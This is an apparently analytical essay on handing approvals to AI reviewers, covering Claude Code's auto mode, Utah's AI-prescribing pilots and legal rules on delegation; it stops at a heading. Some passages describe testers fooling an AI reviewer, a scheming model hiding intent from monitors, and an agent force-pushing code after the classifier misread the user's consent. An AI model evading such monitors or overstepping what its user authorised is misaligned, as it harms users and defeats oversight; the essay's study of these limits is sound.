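Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for Team plan customers. The company still called frequent prompts "a safe default" and presented auto mode as a safer alternative to switching off all checks. It advised people to use it in isolated environments, where mistakes could do little damage. About a month later, OpenAI released Auto-review as an option between frequent prompts and unrestricted access.

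Auto mode became generally available on 10 July. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or organisation had already set a different default. By then the company was comparing auto mode with the average user clicking through prompts, and arguing that the old default was less safe than it looked. This claim is much stronger than the one in March, and it concerns average users. Developers who read every prompt carefully got the new default too, although they can switch back with a keystroke.

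In August Anthropic left auto mode optional for enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review the change. On 28 September, according to Anthropic's release notes, it became the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, "on every plan and provider". Enterprise developers with an up-to-date version now start in auto mode unless a setting changes this, while those with older versions may still start in Manual. Developers at organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information, also start in Manual but can switch to auto mode.

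Anthropic has been more cautious about unattended runs. It made auto mode the default for some of them on 29 September, but reversed the change on 16 October. These runs now start in Manual mode, in which Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged approval beforehand.

Auto mode has since spread beyond programming. According to a release note of 21 October, Anthropic had turned it on by default in Claude Science wherever it was available. The next day Anthropic announced that new sessions in most Claude apps would start in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. It promised to email enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

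In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office tasks, most new tasks for enterprise customers still start with manual approval, according to Anthropic's help page. The exception is the Chrome browser panel, where tasks start with automatic approval unless an owner switches the panel back to manual. Staff can't permanently approve a tool that changes data in a connected service unless an owner allows it.

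### What the makers leave to people

Neither company recommends an AI reviewer for everything. Anthropic built auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination. To do this, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. By default, the classifier also blocks the agent from approving its own code changes or merging changes that no human has approved.

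Some requests bypass the classifier and go to a person. According to Anthropic, no mode automatically approves the use of tools in connected services for which the organisation has required a prompt, or of tools whose makers require the user's own answer. In Codex, a person must still approve an agent's access to desktop applications.

Anthropic recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. Its engineers concede that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. They intended it for people who would otherwise skip the checks, and for tasks where the extra safety of careful checking isn't worth the effort.

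Both companies also say that their reviewers don't guarantee safety. OpenAI's testers managed to mislead Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused, and the company doesn't expect such systems ever to offer certainty. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as protection from scheming, because a model that strategically hides its intent might make requests that look harmless. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's classifier can stop a deceptive model whose action breaks a rule, since it never relies on the model's stated reasons, but it has little basis for blocking an action that looks innocent.

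Customers also exclude some actions from automatic approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three companies that use the product, gives examples. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode for work on production infrastructure and checks each step by hand, because "you're still responsible for what happens". Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Kai Zhou at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all coding but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out.

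Kunsman's exception fits the makers' argument well, because the worse a mistake would be, the more human time it is worth spending to prevent it. Magnussen's is harder to explain this way, since Magnussen would rather not have Claude communicate with another person in their place, even if the Slack message is accurate and harmless. This suggests that even satisfied customers want some approvals for reasons other than preventing harm. Three companies that Anthropic chose to write about are not a representative sample, but Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate their reservations.

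### When the classifier misreads consent

Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had allowed. In most cases, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

For instance, a user tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed code changes). The agent tries to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier identifies the risk but lets the action go ahead because the user's instruction seems related. But the user never mentioned force-pushing and may have wanted only a tidier description. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as permission for the next action. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

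For consent, the current manual requires the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "you can force-push" is not enough. An approval covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing approval. If the user says "don't push", the classifier should block every push until the user lifts the restriction. Anthropic still recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen, because the restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. A model still has to apply this standard, and the original problem was that a model misapplied such instructions.

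This weakness is more troubling than an ordinary error rate because the classifier has to judge both whether a deletion is dangerous and whether the developer agreed to it. The first is largely a technical question, and software may well answer it better than a tired developer. The second depends on what the developer meant, and if the words are unclear, only the developer can settle it. If the classifier misreads "clean up the PR" as agreement to a deletion, the developer never gets the chance to refuse, which even a developer who carelessly clicks "yes" without reading has.

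The same thing could happen with payments. Suppose the finance manager writes to the purchasing agent, "Please get the new supplier sorted out this week", and the agent prepares a payment of 40,000 euros. An AI reviewer might correctly find that the invoice is genuine, the goods have arrived and the bank details match. It might then mistake the manager's message for authority to pay, when the manager only wanted the supplier's details entered in the system. The company owes the money, but nobody with authority to approve the payment has approved it.

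A more cautious reviewer would ask the manager whenever the message was ambiguous. But people's messages are often ambiguous, and each question brings back some of the interruptions the reviewer was supposed to remove.

### Whose prompt it is

Anthropic was entitled to change the default in Claude Code because the approval prompt was its own. The prompt was mainly meant to prevent harm, users can restore it, and Anthropic had evidence that the replacement prevented more harm for most people. For approval duties like this, the makers' argument is convincing if the evidence is sound.

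This doesn't mean an AI reviewer may give an approval that somebody else requires from a person. OpenAI's manual calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is technically right because the agent's sandbox is no larger than before. But suppose a company's policy requires a senior engineer to approve every change to the customer database. The policy specifies who must review, so using an AI reviewer instead breaches it, however good the AI is at spotting bad changes. For the same reason, an insurer in Arizona can't replace its medical director with a more accurate model.

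If an AI reviewer is better than a human at catching errors, an engineer bound by the policy has a strong case to put to the people who can amend it. Supporters of AI reviewers might argue that no amendment is needed, because the policy exists to prevent bad changes and the company follows its spirit by using whatever prevents more of them. But the policy may have other purposes too, and an engineer bound by it often can't tell whether it does.

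As with Ramp's default workflows, a software update can put a company in breach without anyone noticing. If the company's policy relied on Claude Code's old prompts and nobody had set a permission mode, its developers have been starting in auto mode since they installed a recent version. The classifier blocks changes to production databases by default, but a developer can override many such blocks with an explicit enough request, without the senior engineer being told.

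Administrators can prevent this by disabling auto mode. They can also make Manual the starting mode, although developers can still switch out of it, or write an ask rule for particular commands, which brings up a prompt even in auto mode. With ask rules, the AI reviewer handles the routine prompts and people answer only those that a policy requires. Fewer prompts might also improve the human approvals, since people in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. But Claude Code shows the prompt to whoever is running the session. If that is a junior developer and the policy requires a senior engineer's approval, the company still needs a way to send the request to the senior engineer.

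## The case for automating by kind of decision and in stages

A company that uses ask rules in a coding tool already divides its approvals between an AI reviewer and people. The third view generalises this division. An organisation may automate an approval if the answer follows from a fixed rule, or if someone can easily undo a mistake. People keep the decisions that call for discretion or could do irreversible harm. Even for approvals it expects to automate, the organisation should start with full human review and relax it only as the system builds a good record.

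The purchasing agent might pay the monthly electricity bill whenever it matches the contract, while the finance manager still decides whether to pay a 40,000-euro invoice from a new supplier. If the agent's recommendations on new suppliers then match the manager's decisions for six months, the company might let it pay those suppliers' smaller invoices without approval.

The two tests, whether a decision follows from a rule and whether someone can undo its result, can give different answers. Following an instruction to delete customer records after seven years takes no judgement, but nobody can recover the records if the agent misreads a date. Choosing which of ten adverts to show first takes judgement, but anyone can change the choice an hour later. German and Finnish law rely on the first test, while Singapore's guidance for AI agents puts more weight on the second.

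### Fixed rules in German and Finnish law

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, covers administrative acts, which are binding official decisions in individual cases, such as permits. An authority may issue one entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment".

Discretion here means a choice about what to do once the facts are clear. For example, an official who finds a dangerous building may be able to choose between ordering repairs and closing it. A margin of assessment is latitude in deciding whether a legal concept fits the facts, in areas where courts largely defer to the authority, such as marking state examinations. Section 35a does not allow software to make either kind of decision.

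The requirement of a legal provision matters just as much. Even if a task is mechanical, an office with a backlog can't automate it until someone with the power to make law has publicly permitted it.

German law also makes some allowance for unusual cases. An authority that uses automatic means must still consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automatic process would miss. Tax offices, which have their own legislation, may assess a return automatically unless there is reason for an official to look at it. A taxpayer creates such a reason by writing an explanation in the free-text field provided for this. With a similar field, an employer could keep its automatic rule and still hear from the employee whose third late arrival was due to a hospital appointment.

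Finland's version, in force since May 2023, is more flexible about decisions that only partly need human judgment. An authority may automate a decision if it needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. For example, a caseworker could assess how much help an applicant needs, and software could then calculate the payment and issue the decision. The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance, which in practice excludes models that learned their criteria from data. The person affected must generally be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to reconsider the decision.

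Australian social security law has long been far more permissive. It allows the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make any decision that the head could make, and it treats those decisions as the head's own.

The German test has a gap that matters for AI agents, because it depends on how much latitude the law gives an authority, not on how hard the question is. Whether a trader is "reliable" enough to run a business is a vague question, but German courts review the answer in full, so the authority has no margin of assessment. Section 35a would therefore let lawmakers automate that decision, even though it takes considerable judgement. The ICO's distinction between applying a rule set by a person and evaluating someone would lead to the opposite result, because deciding whether a trader is reliable means evaluating the trader.

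### Singapore's checkpoints for AI agents

In its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to estimate how much harm an agent could do and how likely it is to make mistakes. The potential harm depends on how sensitive the agent's data is, whether it can change things or only read them, whether it can reach outside systems, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Mistakes become more likely as the task gets more complex and as the agent has more freedom to choose its steps.

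The organisation then sets checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's action. The framework suggests checkpoints for high-stakes actions, such as changes to sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as permanent deletions and payments. It also suggests them when an agent does something unusual for that agent, which a list of action types written in advance would not cover.

The German and Singaporean approaches differ on the electricity bill. Paying a bill that matches a contract applies a fixed rule, so software could do it under a German-style test. It is also a payment, and money sent to the wrong account is often hard to recover, so on a plain reading of Singapore's examples a person should approve it. A company could reasonably combine the tests by automating payments that follow a rule, up to an amount it could afford to lose.

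### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has gone further than most governments in putting the stages into practice. On 5 October 2026 the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatment to new patients. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, give basic health information and upload photographs of their face, and the system recommends a treatment. Because practising medicine ordinarily requires a state licence, Nolla needed what Utah calls regulatory mitigation, which temporarily relaxes a state rule for one company and one product.

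The state first limited the kind of decision the system could make. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system may prescribe only low-risk medicines that patients put on their skin. Fixed exclusion rules, known as hard stops, block patients or refer them to a doctor if they are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. The office is less willing to test a use as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to undo.

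Physician oversight then decreases over three stages. For the first 100 patients, two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second stage, the AI system issues the prescriptions and physicians review them afterwards. In the third, physicians review only a sample.

Accounts of the details vary. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, and Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, report that the second stage ends at the 500th case, while Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it covers roughly 500 further patients. Bruce describes the final sample as weekly, but the state's text calls for monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions.

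After treating the 100 patients in the first stage, Nolla may apply to move to the next only if the physicians agreed with the AI system in at least 95% of cases and the system missed no hard stops. The state wants this record to cover "hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients. The office must approve the move for Doctronic, an older pilot that renews existing prescriptions, and the word "apply" suggests that it must also do so for Nolla.

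Nolla can't change the stages on its own. They are in its safety protocol, which is part of the company's agreement with the office, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Any amendment to the protocol must be in writing and signed by all parties, including the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors.

Nolla must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The system then stops prescribing autonomously, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. The state may also end the agreement at any time and for any reason. In its answers, the office mentions no agreement rate that would trigger a return to full review in the final stage, so a gradual decline in quality might get a slower response than one serious injury.

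Doctronic's experience suggests that the stages do limit automation in practice. Its pilot dates from October 2025, but *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in November 2026. The state has also tightened the terms, so that Doctronic, which could originally move on after 250 prescriptions in total, now needs 250 for each group of medicines. This is sensible, because a good record with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence of a good record with antidepressants. After that, reviewers would check a random sample of about 10%, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note by Dinsmore.

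Utah's policymakers distinguish these later checks from approval. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law of 24 November under which a review is meaningful only if a clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific person before it reaches them, and can change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it would not count. By that definition, the second and third stages of Nolla's pilot have no meaningful review. The draft would still allow such systems, but only under a temporary agreement like Nolla's, in which the state openly lifts the duty of meaningful review for a limited time.

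The prescriptions still go out under the licence of a supervising physician, who in the third stage will not have seen most of them. For the renewal pilots, the office says a physician approves each order either directly or through the protocol physicians set for the AI system. Approval through the protocol resembles a standing approval.

### What a sample can detect

How well the third stage protects patients depends on what a sample can reveal. Suppose that a proportion *p* of prescriptions contains a serious mistake, and that a physician checks *n* of them at random and recognises every mistake. The chance that all *n* are fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This gives the following chances:

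| Prescriptions checked | If 1 in 20 is wrong | If 1 in 100 is wrong | If 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | over 99% | 99% | 39% |
| 3,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

If Nolla issued 500 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would contain 50. If a software update caused mistakes in one prescription out of 20, the physicians would very probably notice within a month. If one in 100 were wrong, five patients a month would receive a bad prescription, and more likely than not the physicians would see none of those five in the sample. If one in 1,000 were wrong, the first mistake would take 20 months on average to appear in the sample, and by then about ten patients would have received a bad prescription.

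A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. After *n* checks without a mistake, a reviewer can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. A hundred clean cases are compatible with a rate of almost 3%, and 500 with a rate of almost 0.6%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases. At 50 cases a month, that would take five years, but Utah's pilots can last at most three years, including extensions.

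The 95% agreement threshold has a similar problem. It allows five disagreements in 100 cases, and a system with a true disagreement rate of 10% would still pass about 6% of the time. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions in another Utah pilot, must reach more than 98% agreement over 250 cases and then 99% over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The stricter standard for renewals is surprising because the state considers starting a treatment riskier than renewing one.

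One possible reason is that doctors disagree with each other more often about new patients, in which case it might be impossible for anyone to reach 98%. According to slides from the State of Utah on Doctronic's early results, clinicians agreed with the AI system as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but agreement is not the same as accuracy, because some disagreements are trivial and a doctor and an AI system can make the same mistake.

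The figures in the table are also optimistic, because real reviewers miss mistakes. If a physician recognises only half of them, a sample of 100 has a 39% chance of revealing a problem that affects one patient in 100, down from 63%.

A larger sample would improve the estimate but, unlike prior approval, wouldn't let physicians stop bad prescriptions before they reach patients. With a 10% sample, physicians see only one in ten bad prescriptions, and only after it has reached the patient. To find rare mistakes, an organisation needs other information, such as patients' complaints and targeted checks of unusual cases. German tax legislation requires both targeted and random checks where tax offices use risk-management software. Officials examine the returns that the software flags, as well as a random selection of others, which can reveal problems the software isn't designed to detect.

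### Who draws the line

A common objection is that the people who sort decisions into risky and routine often want them made faster. A finance department with a queue of invoices will be tempted to call most of them routine. It may be right about most of them, but its interest in clearing the queue makes it a poor judge of which ones are routine.

Utah has partly guarded against this. A company may propose its own benchmarks, but the office and the licensing division must approve them, and clinicians from outside the office review the proposal. The agreements are public. But the office aims to foster innovation as well as protect the public, and it chose to run these trials. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter about Doctronic signed by 11 of the 14 members of the Medical Licensing Board. Tanner reports that the board had recommended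 suspending the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. In other words, the board thought the state had classed a matter of judgement as routine. The state continued the pilot, though the board now has a working group that comments on new proposals.

The consumer group Public Citizen warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) of a path on which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Supporters of automating in stages would reply that this is the purpose, provided the evidence justifies each step. But the pressure is mostly toward automating more. Three days of good results rarely prompt anyone to ask for more review, and Fadul already hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating infections such as influenza.

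Most companies have no equivalent of the licensing division. They could get some of the same protection by having internal auditors, rather than the department with the queue, decide which approvals to automate. The auditors would also need the power to restore human review without that department's agreement.

### Small actions and hidden judgement

Classifying actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. If the agent may pay matched invoices under 50,000 euros, a supplier can split a 200,000-euro order into five invoices of 40,000 each, and every payment will pass. A monthly limit on the total paid to each supplier would catch this. Such a limit is harder to write when the actions differ in kind. For example, an agent that reads a confidential file, summarises it and posts the summary to a shared page may have taken three steps that each look harmless.

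The same can happen across patients. Nolla's system may prescribe clindamycin, an antibiotic applied to the skin. One prescription carries little risk, but heavy use of the drug encourages resistant bacteria. Case-by-case human approval has this problem too, because a physician who reviews prescriptions one at a time is unlikely to notice a change in the total. Software that counts prescriptions may handle it better.

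A rule that looks fixed can also require discretion. "Pay if the invoice matches the purchase order" requires judgment when the invoice lists "project support" and the order lists "consulting, phase two". Nolla's hard stop for severe acne uses a fixed score threshold, but someone or something has to assign the score, and Sunil describes an app that works out an "acne severity score" from the patient's photographs. If the hard stop relies on that score, an AI system that underestimates the severity will also fail to refer the patient to a doctor.

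Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage a hidden judgement can do. From 2015 the government used software to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. The software spread a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights, and the government demanded repayment if the result was higher than the income the person had reported. The software did this arithmetic correctly, so the scheme would have passed a test that checked only whether the software applied a fixed rule. But many people on benefits work irregularly, and the assumption that they earned the same amount every fortnight was a judgement with no basis in law. By the time the government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, it had pursued hundreds of thousands of people.

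### Testing the whole system

Robodebt's central mistake was in its design, so an official who checked the arithmetic on each notice would not have found it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues more broadly that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies give agencies an excuse to use faulty software and let the blame fall on the front-line staff who were supposed to catch its mistakes.

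Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that people can perform any oversight it proposes. The public could then examine the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Each stage tests the AI system, and Green's argument implies that the human reviewers need testing too. Utah already publishes its agreements and has outside organisations examine the decision logs. But the quarterly reports it describes track agreement rates, hard stops, referrals to doctors and complaints, none of which measures whether the physicians notice mistakes. Nolla could find out by slipping some deliberately wrong recommendations into the first 100 cases, when the physicians must still approve each recommendation before it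 reaches the pharmacy. If the two physicians missed half of the wrong ones, a 95% agreement rate would be very weak evidence that the system's recommendations are sound.

The proposal has drawbacks. Public justification and approval take time, and a patient who can't get an appointment with a dermatologist may be worse off while the state deliberates. The proposal also fits companies less well than public agencies. A company's board can demand a written case and a trial before the company automates invoice approvals, but the suppliers and customers who bear some of the risk have no vote.

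Testing the whole system also doesn't answer the suspended driver's complaint that nobody considered their case. Green's approach can show that a procedure deserves to replace individual approvals, but it doesn't remove a statutory duty.

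## What a non-delegable duty forbids

Courts use the term "non-delegable duty" for several different rules. Despite the name, some of these rules let the holder pass nearly all the work to someone else, though the holder still bears the duty. People who disagree about whether an AI agent may carry out a non-delegable duty often have different rules in mind.

When the finance manager approves the 40,000-euro invoice, there are four things the manager might hand over:

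- the physical act, such as clicking the button that releases the payment;
- the work of checking, such as comparing the invoice with the purchase order;
- the decision to pay;
- the liability for a payment that turns out to be wrong.

The checking, the decision, the physical act and the liability can be assigned separately. A manager might let an assistant check an invoice and press the button to pay it, but still decide whether to pay. Or an AI agent might check, decide and pay while the manager remains liable for the result. Delegating the physical act rarely causes difficulty, and even American presidents have had a machine, the autopen, sign bills for them. Most disputes concern the other three.

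### Liability that stays with the school

In tort, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, a non-delegable duty is mainly a rule about liability. The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson at a public pool and suffered a serious brain injury. Essex County Council was responsible for her school but did not employ the swimming teacher or the lifeguard, whom an independent contractor had supplied. The girl argued that the council was liable if either of them had been careless.

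Ordinarily the council would not have been liable. Employers are liable for their employees' negligence, but someone who hires an independent contractor is generally liable only for their own mistakes, such as choosing an obviously unsuitable one. The court held that the council had a further duty to ensure that the lessons were carefully taught and supervised, whoever provided them. Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, wrote that the work involved in such a duty "may well be delegable, and usually is". The council could therefore use contractors for every lesson, but it remained liable for their negligence. The Supreme Court ruled before any trial of the facts. In 2015 the High Court found both the teacher and the lifeguard negligent and held the council liable.

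Lord Sumption set aside an older group of cases about dangerous work and hazards on the highway. The remaining non-delegable duties, in his view, have five defining features:

- The injured person is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
- An existing relationship places that person in the defendant's custody or care, and implies that the defendant has taken on a positive duty to protect them.
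- The injured person has no control over how the defendant performs the duty, whether personally or through others.
- The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of the duty, along with the custody or care of the person that goes with it.
- The third party has been negligent in performing that very function, and not in some side matter.

He meant the category to be narrow. A school is not normally liable for a careless bus driver, or for the staff of a zoo that its pupils visit. An organisation is also not liable in this way if its duty was only to arrange a service. An earlier court had rejected a claim against an education authority over a negligent taxi firm, because the authority had to arrange and pay for children's transport but did not have to provide it.

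Nothing in *Woodland* forbids a hospital from letting an AI agent adjust the insulin doses of patients on a ward. But Lady Hale, who agreed with Lord Sumption, wrote that a hospital does not discharge its responsibility "simply by choosing apparently competent people". By the same reasoning, the hospital could not defend itself by showing that it had bought a well-regarded system, or that the system made fewer mistakes than nurses do. With fewer mistakes, the hospital would have to pay compensation less often, but it would still be the one that had to pay.

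This rule does not apply to the purchasing agent, because a company that pays a fraudulent invoice is not a vulnerable person in someone else's care. Anyone who calls the finance manager's approval non-delegable must be relying on another rule.

### Officials who decide in a minister's name

Who makes the decision matters more in public law. Under the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, someone who has been delegated a power may not pass it on. If Parliament gives a licensing board the power to revoke licences, the board can't leave revocations to its secretary unless the statute allows this, expressly or by implication. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the English Court of Appeal held that the suspension of several dockers was void because a port manager had imposed it, when the power to discipline them belonged to the local board. The dockers did not need to show that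 the manager had judged them unfairly.

If the maxim applied strictly to ministers, government would halt, because the law gives them far more decisions than they could consider personally. The courts dealt with this in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). During the war, a senior official had requisitioned a food company's factory, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter personally. Lord Greene rejected the objection, holding that an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own and that the minister must answer to Parliament for it. The minister would also have to answer for giving an important matter to someone too junior.

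Under the *Carltona* principle, the official may do the checking, make the decision and sign the letter, while the minister remains answerable. Lawyers often say that this isn't delegation, because the official acts as the minister.

Ministers do have to make some decisions personally. In 1973 a junior minister made an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the president of Sinn Féin, without trial. Adams was then convicted of trying to escape. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions because the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider the detention personally. The same legislation expressly allowed junior ministers to sign such orders, which the court took as evidence that signing was a separate function from deciding, and that the Secretary of State could delegate only the signing.

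A company policy can be ambiguous in the same way. "The finance manager must approve payments to new suppliers" might mean that the manager's department must approve them, under the manager's authority, or that the manager must consider each one. The first reading is more plausible if the company has always let a deputy approve payments while the manager is on holiday, but this practice doesn't show that software may do what the deputy does.

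### The Mazur case

A recent dispute over an unpaid legal bill tested who may do reserved work and who must answer for it. In 2023 Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart engaged the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, then refused to pay its fees of more than £50,000. The firm hired Goldsmith Bowers Solicitors to recover the money. Peter Middleton, Goldsmith Bowers' head of commercial litigation, drafted the claim, submitted it through the courts' online system and signed the document setting out its details. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, noticed that Middleton had no practising certificate.

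The Legal Services Act 2007 allows only authorised people, such as solicitors, and some exempt people to carry on "the conduct of litigation". Anyone else who does so commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Robert Ashall, a solicitor and director at Goldsmith Bowers, said that he had conduct of the case and that Middleton was supporting him. The two spoke regularly about individual cases and met every month to discuss Middleton's work.

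In September 2025 the High Court ruled that unauthorised staff may support a solicitor who is conducting litigation but may not conduct it themselves, even under a solicitor's supervision. It did not decide whether Middleton had supported the litigation or conducted it. The ruling alarmed much of the profession, because experienced clerks had long started routine claims without a solicitor reading each one. Law centres, charities that give free legal help, sometimes have five caseworkers for each solicitor, and the director of their network feared some might not survive.

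The regulators had not agreed on what the Act allowed. In December 2024 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, told Goldsmith Bowers that Middleton had done nothing unlawful. It then supported the opposite reading of the Act in the High Court. *Lawyers Covered* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm RPC, describes a later report that criticised a missed opportunity in 2022, when the SRA and the Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), another professional body, already interpreted the Act differently and could have referred the question to the body that oversees them both.

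CILEX appealed and won in the Court of Appeal on 31 March 2026. *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026) distinguishes two parts of the statutory phrase. The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, such as issuing a claim or serving documents. To "carry on" the conduct of litigation means to direct and control those tasks and be responsible for them. An unauthorised employee may therefore perform any of the tasks on behalf of a solicitor who retains responsibility, and in law the solicitor is then the one carrying on the litigation.

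Sir Colin Birss, who gave the main judgment, relied partly on a long history of delegation. In 1891 the Court of Appeal accepted a clerk's signature on a court document although the rules required a solicitor's. In 1940 the House of Lords ordered a solicitor to pay the other side's costs after misconduct by a managing clerk, who had been running the case while the solicitor was away from the office for weeks at a time. Birss reasoned that Parliament knew about this practice in 2007 and gave no sign of wanting to end it.

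People who represent themselves have no such power to delegate. Their right to conduct their own litigation is personal, and they can't pass it to an unqualified adviser. A solicitor's clerk may lawfully serve a claim form on the solicitor's behalf, but a consultant who takes responsibility for serving the same form for someone without a solicitor commits an offence. A postal worker who only delivers the form does not. In this sense, non-delegable means that the holder of a right can't authorise anyone else to exercise it, however willing the holder is to accept the blame.

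### Approval in advance or by sample

During the appeal, the Law Society, which represents solicitors, argued that a solicitor must approve every claim before an unauthorised colleague issues it, even if the claim would expire that day and the solicitor could not be reached. The SRA took a less strict position. It accepted that staff could issue simple debt claims under rigorous controls, such as detailed flow charts setting out what to consider and when to ask for help. In such a system, a solicitor might not know that a particular claim existed. The Law Society then adopted this position.

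CILEX replied that the concession undermined the argument for prior approval. If a clerk may lawfully issue a claim that no solicitor has seen, the reason must be that the solicitor remains responsible for it. The court agreed that the Act does not require the degree of prior approval that the Law Society and the SRA had argued for. The right amount of control depends on the circumstances. Some work needs approval in advance, while for routine work it may be enough for the solicitor to meet the clerk regularly and check a sample of the work.

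The court later revised its wording on supervision. Local Government Lawyer's *Law Society issues practice note on conduct of litigation following Mazur appeal* quotes the original, under which a supervised clerk could lawfully conduct litigation "provided" that the solicitor put appropriate arrangements in place. The revised judgment requires those arrangements "as a matter of regulation". Under the new wording, poor supervision alone appears to be a professional breach by the solicitor and does not make the clerk a criminal.

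The solicitor must still be responsible in practice, and being named on the file is not enough. Lady Justice Andrews, who agreed with Birss, wrote that the question is whether the unauthorised person is "in truth" acting on the solicitor's behalf. CILEX itself accepted that a solicitor on a year's sabbatical would not be responsible for claims staff issued in the meantime, although a solicitor on a week's holiday could be. An AI agent could work through a year's worth of claims in an afternoon, so the length of the solicitor's absence would be a poor measure of control over an agent.

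The SRA's new guidance, *Effective supervision*, published on 12 June 2026, allows solicitors to delegate by allocating individual tasks. They can also delegate in a way that resembles a standing approval, by designing a process with clear limits under which staff refer anything non-standard to a supervisor. According to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, the guidance dropped the earlier position that unauthorised staff could only support a solicitor.

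Supervisors may check a sample of files when the work is broadly low-risk and standardised, but the sample must include files that the employee did not choose. In one of the guidance's fictional cases, a firm does a large volume of high-risk work and checks only a small sample because nobody has time to see every file. The SRA would not accept this, and tells such firms to pay for enough supervision. In another, a solicitor with their own caseload looks at the work of ten paralegals every few months, which is also inadequate.

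A third example, also imaginary, shows how badly a process can fail when nobody samples its output. Six paralegals advise buyers of new homes using a template that summarises a developer's standard lease. The developer changes the lease, but nobody updates the template, and the paralegals don't realise they should also read the leases. The supervising partner checks work only when someone asks a tricky question, and the wrong advice continues for more than five years. The firm is fined £15,000 for failing to supervise the drafting, which the partner could lawfully have delegated.

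Solicitors can also divide a task so that they keep the part that needs judgement. In an example that the SRA treats as sound, staff at a personal injury firm draft letters to medical experts and summarise the experts' reports. The solicitor decides whether each report is adequate and whether it helps or harms the client's claim. An AI agent could do the drafting and summarising under the same arrangement, although a solicitor who read only the summary might base those decisions on the agent's mistakes.

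### Signing court papers in the United States

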